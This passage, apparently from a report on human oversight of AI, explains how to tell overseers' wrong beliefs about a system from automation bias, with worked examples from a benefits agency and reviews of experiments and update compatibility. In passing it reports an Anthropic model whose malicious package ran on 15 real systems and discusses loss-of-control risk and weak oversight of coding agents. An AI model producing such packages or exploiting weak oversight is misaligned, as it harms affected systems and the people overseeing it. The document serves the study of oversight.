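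One of Harrington's examples is the death of a patient at a Tennessee hospital in 2017, after a nurse gave the wrong drug before a scan. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was a "floater" who moved between departments and had less experience with radiology work. A court convicted the nurse, but the managers who had put her in that position did not face the same scrutiny. They may have thought that the staffing was adequate, which would fit one of Harrington's templates, in which a controller believes that the necessary resources are in place when they are insufficient. Or they may have known that the staffing was inadequate and had no money for more, in which case correcting their beliefs would not have changed anything.

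To check a manager's belief, an analyst can ask what error rate the staffing plan is based on and where that number came from. It may come from the supplier's brochure, or from a trial in which the best caseworkers had as much time as they wanted. The analyst can then ask someone with no quota to recheck a random sample of files the caseworkers have approved. At the benefits agency, about one in ten approved files would still be wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about 20 errors, whereas a manager who believes the caseworkers correct every mistake would expect none.

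The caseworkers might also approve wrong files because they trust the program too much (automation bias), but then they would miss errors even on quiet days. If the quota is the cause, they will correct most of the errors when there are 200 files and let many through when there are 400.

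## Decide whether a failure came from a wrong belief or from automation bias

When a caseworker approves a faulty file without opening it, the log entry is the same whether she believed the program was reliable, had thirty more files to close, or simply accepted what was on the screen. The agency needs to know the reason before it can choose a remedy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. People who are wrong about how often an AI system is right may do better if someone tells them its accuracy on test cases. People who know its accuracy but still follow it at the wrong moments may lack the motivation to process the information in front of them. They may need better incentives, a better display, or a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them enter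 their own first.

Each remedy does little for the other problem. A caseworker who already knows the program's error rate gains nothing from hearing it again. Making her enter her own answer before she sees the program's takes time on every file, including the many where the program is right.

### The case for automation bias

Automation bias is the use of automation as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes this definition and credits it to several works, including a 1996 chapter by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Before the benefits agency had its payslip program, the caseworker read the payslips because she had no other way to find out a household's income. Now the program shows her a figure, and she stops reading the payslips. On this definition,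 she may have no particular belief about how accurate the figure is.

Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), examined the mental processes behind both and gave attention the central role. They report that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. So if the caseworker had to answer the phone while reviewing files, she would probably check the program less, even though she had learned nothing new about it.

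In the strongest version of the account, the bias comes from how attention works and would persist even if the person held a correct belief. It should then appear in experts as well as beginners, and in people who can state the program's error rate. The caseworker should also defer more to a program than to a colleague with the same record. The remedy would be to change the task. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which reports that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

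Experiments on automation bias do not always distinguish it from a wrong belief. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of a system after people had repeatedly seen it work. They compared wrong advice, which they associate with automation bias, with missing advice, which they associate with complacency. But the participants had good reason to expect the system to work again. Unless researchers also ask participants what they expected, either a wrong belief or automation bias can explain why they missed the failure.

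### Objections to automation bias

One objection to the term "automation bias" is that it describes what happened without explaining it. "She followed wrong advice because of automation bias" may mean only that she followed wrong advice. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* makes the milder criticism that researchers knew well when complacency occurred and how to prevent it but had no strong psychological theory of it. The paper offers a connectionist computational model, which represents thinking as the activity of many simple linked units. The model reproduces the basic effect, as well as the influence of task complexity, variation in the automation's reliability, and periodically handing control back to the operator.

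This partly answers the objection. If researchers can produce, vary and reduce a behaviour under known conditions, it is worth naming even before they agree on its cause. But a model can reproduce a result without working the way people do. And variation in a system's reliability could affect what people believe about it as easily as how closely they watch it.

A second objection is that nobody can call an overseer complacent without a standard for how much she should have checked. Suppose a program is wrong 1% of the time and checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5%. A sensible caseworker will check nothing, and ten errors in every 1,000 files will get through. An inspector who reads only those ten files will find that the caseworker trusted the program every time and it was wrong. The inspector would have to look at the other 990 files to see that the caseworker was behaving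 sensibly.

The same reasoning may explain a result that Kahn and colleagues find paradoxical. They cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose staff check 10% of the files from a program that is wrong 1% of the time, and 80% of the files from a program that is wrong 20% of the time. If a check always finds the error, they miss 90% of the first program's errors and 20% of the second's. They look far more biased with the first program, yet they let through only 9 errors per 1,000 files with it, compared with 40 with the second.

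### Objections to the process-model account

The process-model account has the opposite weakness. After almost any error, an investigator can think of a belief that would have made the action sensible. If the caseworker left a file unread because she was tired, the investigator can still say she "believed that one more unread file would do no harm".

To avoid this, the investigator should ask what else the supposed belief predicts. If the caseworker thinks the score draws on tax records, she should be surprised to find them missing from the developer's list of inputs, and should then give high scores less weight. If the belief predicts only the error it was meant to explain, the investigator has probably invented it. The best evidence dates from before the error, such as a training slide, an email or an estimate she gave in a survey.

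What people say afterwards is less reliable, because "I thought the program had checked that" is easier to admit than "I didn't look". The people who choose the explanation also have interests. An agency that would like to keep its program and retrain its staff benefits from a diagnosis of automation bias, while the staff's union may prefer a diagnosis of wrong belief because it draws attention to what the agency failed to tell staff.

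Careful analysts can also disagree about how to classify a case, such as that of the officials in Barrett and colleagues' scenario who relaxed safety rules. An agency can measure this disagreement by having two analysts classify the same failures separately. Suppose they sort 40 failures into "wrong belief" and "something else". Each puts 24 (60%) in the first group, and they agree on 28 (70%). They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% by chance alone. They therefore achieved (70 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52) = 37.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance, a measure called Cohen's kappa. This agreement is too weak to justify redesigning the agency's training.

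### Work out when a check is worth making

Both objections become easier to handle once the analyst has a standard for how much checking was right. A check is worth making when

believed chance of error × loss from an error > cost of a check.

Suppose the benefits agency has another program that compares the income each household declares with its payslips and reports any mismatch. The caseworker can send a letter accusing the household of hiding income, or check the file first. If a wrong accusation is 20 times as bad as spending the time on a check, she should check whenever she thinks the chance of error is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

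She believes that only 1% of the reports are wrong, but the true rate is 8%. If she sends 1,000 letters without checking, 80 will be wrong, which will cost as much as 80 × 20 = 1,600 checks, so checking all 1,000 would cost less. But she expects only ten wrong letters, which would cost as much as 200 checks, so skipping the checks is reasonable given her belief. Her failure came from a wrong process model, because she would have made the checks if she had known the true rate.

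If a colleague knows that the rate is 8% and still skips the checks, a wrong belief about the rate can't be the reason. The reason could be automation bias or one of several other things, each of which raises the threshold above 8%.

| Her situation | Threshold for checking |
|---|---|
| She thinks that a check finds only half the errors | 10% |
| A backlog has doubled what a check costs her | 10% |
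| A wrong accusation costs her only four times as much as a check, because the household bears the rest | 25% |

The backlog is a workload problem, and the uneven share of the loss has to do with incentives. Her doubt about the value of a check is a belief about her own work, not the program, and it may be true. She may also know the average but be wrong about the type of file in front of her. For example, she may believe the program is nearly perfect on households with one employer.

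The analyst should therefore ask four questions. How many of 100 reports like this one are wrong? How many of the wrong ones would she find by checking? How long does a check take, and what would she have to leave undone? What happens to her, and to the household, if an accusation is wrong?

The answer also depends on the size of the loss, which is partly a value judgment. An accused family might say that a wrong letter is 2,000 times as bad as a check. The threshold for checking would then be an error rate of 0.05%, so the caseworker should have checked even if the rate were 1%, as she believed. Her false belief about the program would no longer explain her failure, and the analyst should ask how much harm she thought a letter would do to a family.

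Few people do this calculation at work. The test shows only whether a person's beliefs would make the action reasonable, and it works best when the numbers are far from the threshold. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, gives one reason for caution. Participants saw profiles of criminal defendants and an AI's recommendation, then gave both the probability that each defendant would be arrested again and a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities did not translate uniformly into the predictions, and people were better at giving probabilities than at making the decision. If a caseworker estimates the error rate at 4% or 6%, her estimate is weak evidence of whether she will check.

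### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

Guo and colleagues break down failures more formally. Their method applies when a person gives her own answer, sees the AI's, and then chooses between them. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if people accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes up the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right with the difficulty of deciding well about a particular case.

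For example, suppose the caseworker and the payslip program disagree about 100 files, and exactly one of them is right each time.

| Type of file | Number | Program right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Irregular wages | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The method compares four scores:

- **Baseline (60).** This is the better of always following the program, which gets 60 files right, and always following the caseworker, which gets 40.
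- **Benchmark (76).** An ideal decision-maker would follow the program on regular wages and the caseworker on irregular ones, and would get 48 + 28 files right.
- **Actual score (62).** The caseworker accepts the program's answer on 50 regular and 20 irregular files. On average, this gets 40 + 2 + 6 + 14 files right.
- **Best score at her reliance level (72).** She accepts 70 answers in all. If she had chosen the best 70, she would have accepted all 60 regular files and 10 irregular ones.

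She could gain at most 76 − 60 = 16 files from combining the two sources. Her *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting too many answers, is (76 − 72) ÷ 16 = 25% of that gain. Her *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting the wrong ones, is (72 − 62) ÷ 16 = 62.5%.

She does rely on the program too much, since the ideal number of acceptances is 60. But suppose a manager warns her about this and she cuts her acceptances to 60 without changing the mix of files. Her score falls to about 59, slightly worse than if she followed the program every time, because she still doesn't know which files to doubt.

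Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers had not improved results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did accept more of its answers than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

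In a third experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgments to the AI's. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation, but a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. This is a little puzzling, because people can't tell from a single overall figure which reviews the AI gets wrong.

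The two losses narrow down the cause of a failure but do not identify it. A large reliance loss could come from a wrong belief about the program's overall accuracy or from automation bias. A large discrimination loss could come from a wrong belief about the error boundary, an inability to spot errors, or a lack of effort. The method is most useful for ruling out causes. If the reliance loss is close to zero, a campaign against trusting the program too much will achieve very little.

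It also cannot measure people who never form their own view, because it assumes that everyone forms one before consulting the AI. These are the people Mosier and Skitka's definition describes.

### Failing to notice errors, or being slow to object

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose another distinction, taken from signal detection theory, between *sensitivity* and *response bias*. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error when she sees some evidence of one. Low sensitivity can lead a caseworker to overlook a discrepancy, while response bias can lead her to notice it and let it pass.

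In the standard version of the theory, an analyst calculates sensitivity from the shares of wrong and right outputs that a person objects to. The analyst converts each share into a distance on the bell curve, then subtracts the distance for right outputs from the distance for wrong ones. Someone who objects to 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones scores about 1.5, as does someone who objects to 84% and 30%. They are equally good at spotting errors, but the second objects much more readily. A third person who objects to 30% and 10% scores only 0.8, and urging her to speak up more often would mostly produce false alarms.

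A wrong belief can produce *response bias*, just as automation bias can. Suppose two caseworkers look briefly at each of 1,000 mismatch reports, 80 of which are wrong. Both have a sensitivity of 1.5, and both fully check any report they think has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. One knows that 8% of reports are wrong, while the other believes that 1% are.

| | Knows the rate is 8% | Believes the rate is 1% |
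|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports she checks | 69 of 80 | 29 of 80 |
| Right reports she checks | 312 of 920 | 30 of 920 |

The second caseworker misses 51 wrong reports and the first misses 11, though they are equally good at noticing discrepancies and follow the same rule. An analyst who measured only sensitivity and response bias would find that the second is reluctant to object and might blame automation bias. The analyst can tell a wrong belief from automation bias by asking the caseworker how often she thinks the reports are wrong.

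Low sensitivity can also have many causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which likewise treats monitoring as a signal detection task, lists badly designed interfaces, poorly presented cues, too little time, and shortcomings in a person's attention, motivation or training. Only some of these causes lie with the caseworker, so the agency should check whether she finds more errors with a better interface before it concludes anything about her.

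Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, for which the analyst first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without an agreed standard, a caseworker who accepts an output because she considers it fair will seem to have missed that it was unfair.

### Cadets and civilians

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish a wrong belief from automation bias by behaviour alone. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether it was right. They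 compared the cadets with 702 people who had taken part in an identical experiment in 2022. These participants came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers called it automation bias when a person switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and algorithm aversion when a person did not follow correct advice. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to work out the answer.

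| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The bottom row may not mean much. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 easier trials with AI advice in total. The number in the table is almost exactly the same, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer counts as having rejected correct advice.

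The evidence is stronger that cadets and the public respond differently to wrong advice. The researchers looked only at easier trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and experience of and trust in AI. They estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's would be automation bias errors.

The errors may have been reasonable. Nobody asked the participants how often they thought the adviser was wrong. An adviser described as having "extensive testing" was as likely to be wrong as one without it, so anyone who took the description as a sign of accuracy got a false belief from the experiment. The cadets did, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and it is how people would behave if their beliefs about reliability guided their decisions. The young civilians hardly distinguished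 between the two kinds of adviser.

Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. This counts against a special tendency to defer to machines, at least in this task. It also agrees with the chest X-ray study that Shin cites, in which bad advice did similar harm whatever its supposed source.

Skill might also explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, about what guessing would have given. Someone who knows she is guessing should accept advice from almost anyone. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers allowed for the other differences. General trust in AI and experience with it did not predict this either. This is evidence that people's general opinions of AI don't explain who followed wrong advice, but their beliefs about this particular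 adviser still could.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part three years later, had been selected by a military academy, and received a little course credit for finishing. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it doesn't show what cadets would do if an AI gave no warning.

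### How one person can have both problems

Automation bias and a wrong process model are competing explanations for a failure only if automation bias is a cause in its own right. If the term means following a machine's wrong advice, as in the cadet study, a false belief can be one of the reasons for automation bias.

The six-part model of a human controller that Harrington uses for hazard analysis has room for both. Several of her templates describe someone who fails to check for reasons other than a false belief about the system:

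- She has the responsibility to act on the information she receives and none to question it.
- Her goals conflict with those of the system. In one of Harrington's examples, a hospital requires clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour, and they start to mark results as acknowledged before they have properly read them.
- She has received a negative response when she questioned instructions in the past.

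Automation bias probably belongs under information processing, where one template describes a person who believes information because it shows what she expected to see. A template in another part of the model combines a wrong belief with automation bias. In it, a controller wrongly thinks the risk of error is minimal, so she pays less attention to feedback and is less likely to notice her mistake.

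The right diagnosis can also change over time. Suppose that when the mismatch program was new, 1% of its reports were wrong. The caseworker knew this and reasonably stopped checking. In March, a change in the format of payslips raised the rate to 8%, but nobody told her, so her belief became wrong. In June, the agency sent her the new figure. She read it and could repeat it correctly, but went on approving reports as before. By July, her belief was right, and the cause of her failure to check was probably habit, which could come close to automation bias. Wrongful letters from these three periods would need three different explanations.

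A court may not need to know why people accepted a system's output. *Believing or doubting*, published by the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes a case in which bank employees relied on a credit score systematically and never contested it. The court concluded that their involvement in the decision was not meaningful. But if the bank wanted its employees to start catching errors, it would have to find out whether they thought the score was nearly always right, had no authority to contest it, or had stopped checking it.

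### Make the diagnosis

An investigator should test for automation bias directly rather than infer it from the lack of another explanation, because the evidence for another cause may just be missing. One test is to give the caseworker some old files without the program's answer, and later similar files with a wrong answer attached. If she finds the errors in the first set and misses them in the second, the answer is influencing her. The investigator can then attribute some of the wrong answers to a colleague with the same error rate. If she follows those just as readily, she relies too much on advice in general.

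The table starts with the explanations that are easiest to check.

| What the investigator finds | Likely explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| At the true error rate, checking would have cost more than it saved | The overseer made no mistake | Ask the people who would suffer from an error how large the loss is |
| She had no power to object, or objecting would have got her into trouble | Lack of authority, or incentives | Find out what happened to the last person who objected |
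| She checks on quiet days but not on busy ones | Workload, or complacency under several tasks | Reduce her other tasks and see whether she checks more |
| She thought the error rate was below the threshold, and it was above | Wrong belief about the program's accuracy | Tell her the true rate and see whether she starts to check |
| She knows the overall rate but checks the wrong files | Wrong belief about the error boundary | Ask her to predict the program's accuracy for each type of file |
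| She looks for errors but does not find them | Low sensitivity, because of the display or her training | Give her more time and a better screen |
| She knows the rate, has time and authority, and finds errors when working alone, but accepts the program's wrong answers | Automation bias | Attribute the same answers to a colleague; she should follow them less often |
| She follows a colleague's wrong answers just as readily | Too much deference to advice of any kind | Have her record her own answer before she sees anyone else's |
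| The only evidence of her belief is the error itself, or two analysts disagree | Undetermined | Measure the beliefs of other overseers who do the same job |

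## Correct wrong beliefs and keep them correct as the system changes

When overseers hold a wrong belief about an AI system, the obvious remedy is to tell them the truth. But telling them has to work again for every new employee and on every busy day, so it makes sense to try other things first. A reasonable order is:

1. Change the system so that the belief people naturally form is true, or so that acting on it does little harm.
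2. Improve the feedback, so that people can find out when they are wrong.
3. Describe the system's failures to the people who oversee it.
4. Train people and warn them.

The overseer has to do more with each step down the list. The driver who swerved around a pothole thought her car was still steering because it held its speed. If turning the wheel switched off both steering and speed control, the car would slow down and she would know. A brighter icon would help only if she looked at it, and a page in the manual only if she remembered it. Similarly, Anthropic's staff wrongly believed that their test environments had no internet connection. Disconnecting the environments makes that belief true, which is much safer than reminding staff to question it.

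The first remedy also requires less diagnosis, because if a design makes a mistake harmless, it matters little whether a false belief, automation bias or fatigue caused it.

Changing the system is not always possible. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites interviews in which developers said that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways. The data needed to correct rare failures can also be expensive. Changing a system to make a belief true can create new problems too. The benefits agency could connect its model to the tax records that the caseworker thinks the model uses, but the data-protection authority might well object. Listing the model's real inputs beside the score would be easier.

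### Three design principles

Leveson argues that operator error is a product of the environment the operator works in. Dobbe relays three principles from Leveson for designing that environment.

*Redundant paths* give the overseer more than one way to keep the system safe, so that a single error cannot stop her from acting. If the payment system ignores a caseworker's instruction, she should be able to ring the payments office, and the household should have a number to call too. The second path must not share the first one's faults. An agency that used a second language model to check the first would gain less than it might expect. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

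*Incremental control* gives the overseer enough time and feedback to act in steps where possible. The caseworker could first ask for documents, then hold back part of the payment, and suspend the rest only if the household does not reply. If she wrongly believes that a high score means hidden income, the documents may show her the mistake before the household's rent is due. Acting in steps also restores some of the room to experiment that Leveson thinks operators need.

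*Error tolerance* means that the overseer can notice a reversible mistake and recover from it before it does unacceptable harm. For example, suspensions might take effect after ten days, during which the caseworker's screen shows any new documents from the household. The delay alone would achieve little, because the caseworker would have no reason to change her mind without new information.

These principles are harder to apply to AI agents, which can take many steps before anyone checks them. People have time to undo an agent's mistakes when it edits a copy of a database, but not when it can publish software, as Anthropic found when a malicious package from one of its models ran on 15 real systems.

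### Give overseers feedback in time to use it

The appeals office could send caseworkers the results of appeals in their own cases at almost no cost. But caseworkers would hear only about households that appealed, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of decisions.

Random checks can be slow to reveal a change. Suppose an overseer checks ten of a program's outputs every week and recognises every error in them. The program's error rate then rises from 2% to 8%. The chance that she sees no error in a week falls only from 0.98¹⁰ = 82% to 0.92¹⁰ = 43%. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a rise, a week without errors should lower her estimate only to 35%.

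After four weeks she has made 40 checks. The chance of seeing no errors is 45% at the old rate and 4% if the rate has risen to 8%, so a month without errors is good evidence against such a rise. A month with one error is harder to interpret, because 55% of months would have at least one even at the old rate. She needs to decide in advance how many errors should prompt an investigation.

| Number of checks | Time at ten a week | Errors that prompt an investigation | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of detecting a rise to 8% |
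|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 week | 1 or more | 18% | 57% |
| 40 | 4 weeks | 3 or more | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 5 or more | 5% | 91% |

Only the last rule is reliable, but it takes ten weeks. If the program produces 2,000 outputs a week, the higher rate adds 1,200 errors over those ten weeks. She would do better to make 100 checks in the week after any change to the program or the rules, and fewer when nothing has changed.

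It also helps to check the types of file where errors are most likely to have increased. Suppose the whole increase comes from one type that makes up a fifth of the total. The error rate for that type must then have risen from 2% to 32%. If she checks ten files of that type, the chance of seeing no error is about 2%, compared with 43% for ten files picked at random from all types. She can use the loss scenarios from the hazard analysis to decide which types to check separately.

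Tan gives a standard rule that after *n* independent checks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Forty such checks put that limit at about 7.5%. Lowering it to 2% takes 150 checks, or 15 weeks at ten a week. The result applies only to the version tested, so the overseer has to start counting again after each update. If the supplier updates the program every three months, an overseer doing ten checks a week will never reach 150.

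### Tell overseers where the system fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested "behaviour descriptions", short notes about how an AI performs on a particular type of case. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and notes on two types of case that the AI often got wrong.

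On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the AI's answers and the notes were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. They were no more accurate on the satellite images, which people working alone classified with about 90% accuracy. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any of the three tasks than that of people who saw the AI's answers without the notes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

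The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker, on which the AI was right only one time in five. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and the notes removed this harm. The notes did not help with reviews that contained more than three exclamation marks, although the AI was again right only one time in five. Each review had only two possible answers, so people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants did not know whether to override the AI. A note with an instruction to override it might have worked better.

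The notes also led people to rely more on the AI in cases without a note. This was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was right in 95% of those cases. In practice, an incomplete set of notes could do harm, because overseers may assume that an output without a note is safe, much as clinicians may misread the lack of an alert.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, help people decide what to do, and cover only failures that are common or serious. For the benefits agency's payslip program, a suitable note might be: "If a file has several employers or irregular hours, read the payslips yourself. The program gets about one in three of these files wrong."

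Lessons can do more than notes. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find types of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each type. In each lesson, participants judged an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, then read the description and saw more examples. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

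The participants had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Each condition below had about 50 people.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after examples and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after full lessons and with advice on screen | 79.9% |

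Only the full lessons produced a significant improvement over using the AI without lessons (*p* = 0.042). People who had taken them also answered faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. In the team's earlier work, people saw examples and had to describe the AI's weak spots themselves, and only half did so accurately. This is a good reason to tell people what the weak spots are instead of relying on them to notice.

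All participants also received a card that listed the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and purpose, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on certain types of photograph. Some entries were hard to use. For example, the card gave an accuracy of 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights, but someone who knew how many traffic lights there were would not need the AI. The figure for photographs without cars was more useful, because a person can usually see whether a photograph has cars in it.

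The same method did not help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5, an older language model. They were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the model's explanations often showed its uncertainty already, and because the model was much better than people working alone.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for other reasons for this failure. They judged whether a pattern is worth teaching by its coverage and its error ratio. *Coverage* is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among cases that fit it. The payslip program makes 94 errors per 1,000 files, 70 of them in the 200 hard files. "Hard files" therefore has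 a coverage of 70 ÷ 94 = 74% and an error ratio of 70 ÷ 130 = 0.54, so it is well worth teaching.

Stringham and colleagues treated a ratio of 0.5 as high enough. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found five such patterns for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. If newer models follow the same trend, a short list of weaknesses will leave most of their errors unexplained. The automatic methods that Stringham and colleagues tested also found the patterns inconsistently, so some earlier lessons may have taught the wrong thing.

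They also changed the measure from accuracy to how well people could predict when the model would fail. Teaching people the patterns improved these predictions, although it had not improved accuracy in the earlier study. Knowing when to doubt a model does not give people a better answer, as Steyvers and colleagues also found, so an agency that teaches caseworkers where a program fails should also give them someone to ask.

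### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Many developers show overseers an explanation of each answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports a series of trials with more than 1,500 participants, including the law school exam experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The tasks also included judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had many opportunities to correct the other.

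Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with just showing how confident the AI was. For the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

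The researchers also tried a version in which the AI argued for both its first and second choices whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no warning about errors the AI made with high confidence.

Later work on language models follows a similar pattern. A review of this work in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that explanations can increase reliance, while statements of uncertainty can reduce it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could affect code review when a coding agent submits its changes with an explanation, and the reviewer confirms what the agent meant to do instead of judging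 the code independently. They expect even careful reviewers to do this. They did not measure the effect, but a company could easily test it by hiding the explanation until reviewers have recorded their own opinion.

### Train and warn people last

Training is still necessary because no design can remove every wrong belief. But Tan, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, notes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it. A general warning about automation bias can also lead people who already give the AI too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, to give it even less.

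Seeing a system fail changes how much people use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams, and introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though an AI that fails at something easy might seem especially untrustworthy. Trainers should therefore not assume that failures on easy tasks will affect people more than other failures. If they want people to learn which cases to check, they should tell them which ones and then test whether they learned.

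### An update can make a correct belief wrong

A correct belief about an AI system can become wrong when the developer improves the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

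Suppose the old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on younger people, and the doctor caught every one by checking all her younger patients. The new version makes only 20 errors per 1,000, all on elderly patients, whom she does not check. The number of errors she misses rises from 0 to 20. Her checks on younger patients now find nothing wrong, which she could easily take as proof that the update worked.

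Bansal and colleagues tested this with the same assembly-line game in which players learned when to overrule Marvin. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they did worse than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to relearn when to overrule it.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the hospital example, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 98%. Even a score this high does not guarantee safety, which depends on whether the overseer checks the cases that have become worse.

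Real scores can be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, the second version was clearly better overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the first version had got right. Few updates involve such a large increase in data, so this is probably an extreme case.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

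total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a very compatible update could be noticeably less accurate. A developer who chooses the most accurate version may leave the overseer to deal with more new errors.

The benefits agency cannot set λ for a model it buys, but it can require the supplier to announce every update and to run both versions on the same cases first. The notice should describe the kinds of cases that only the old version got right. If the doctor read "The new version makes more mistakes on elderly patients, so check those yourself," she would know what to change. "Accuracy has improved from 95% to 98%" would be true but would probably make her less careful.

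If the new version makes many new errors, the agency should retrain staff before switching to it, and then ask them to predict how it will do on some of the affected cases. Cabrera and colleagues also suggest repeating the developer's analysis after an update and issuing new descriptions. Outdated descriptions may be worse than none, because people will keep checking cases that no longer need checking.

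A large update also calls for a new hazard analysis. The analyst can go back to the table of beliefs that each overseer needs and check which ones the update has made false. Barrett and colleagues offer a list of prompts about AI that can help find new causes of lost control. The same review makes sense when the benefit rules, the caseload or the use of the scores changes, even if the model stays the same.

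### Match safeguards to what the model can do

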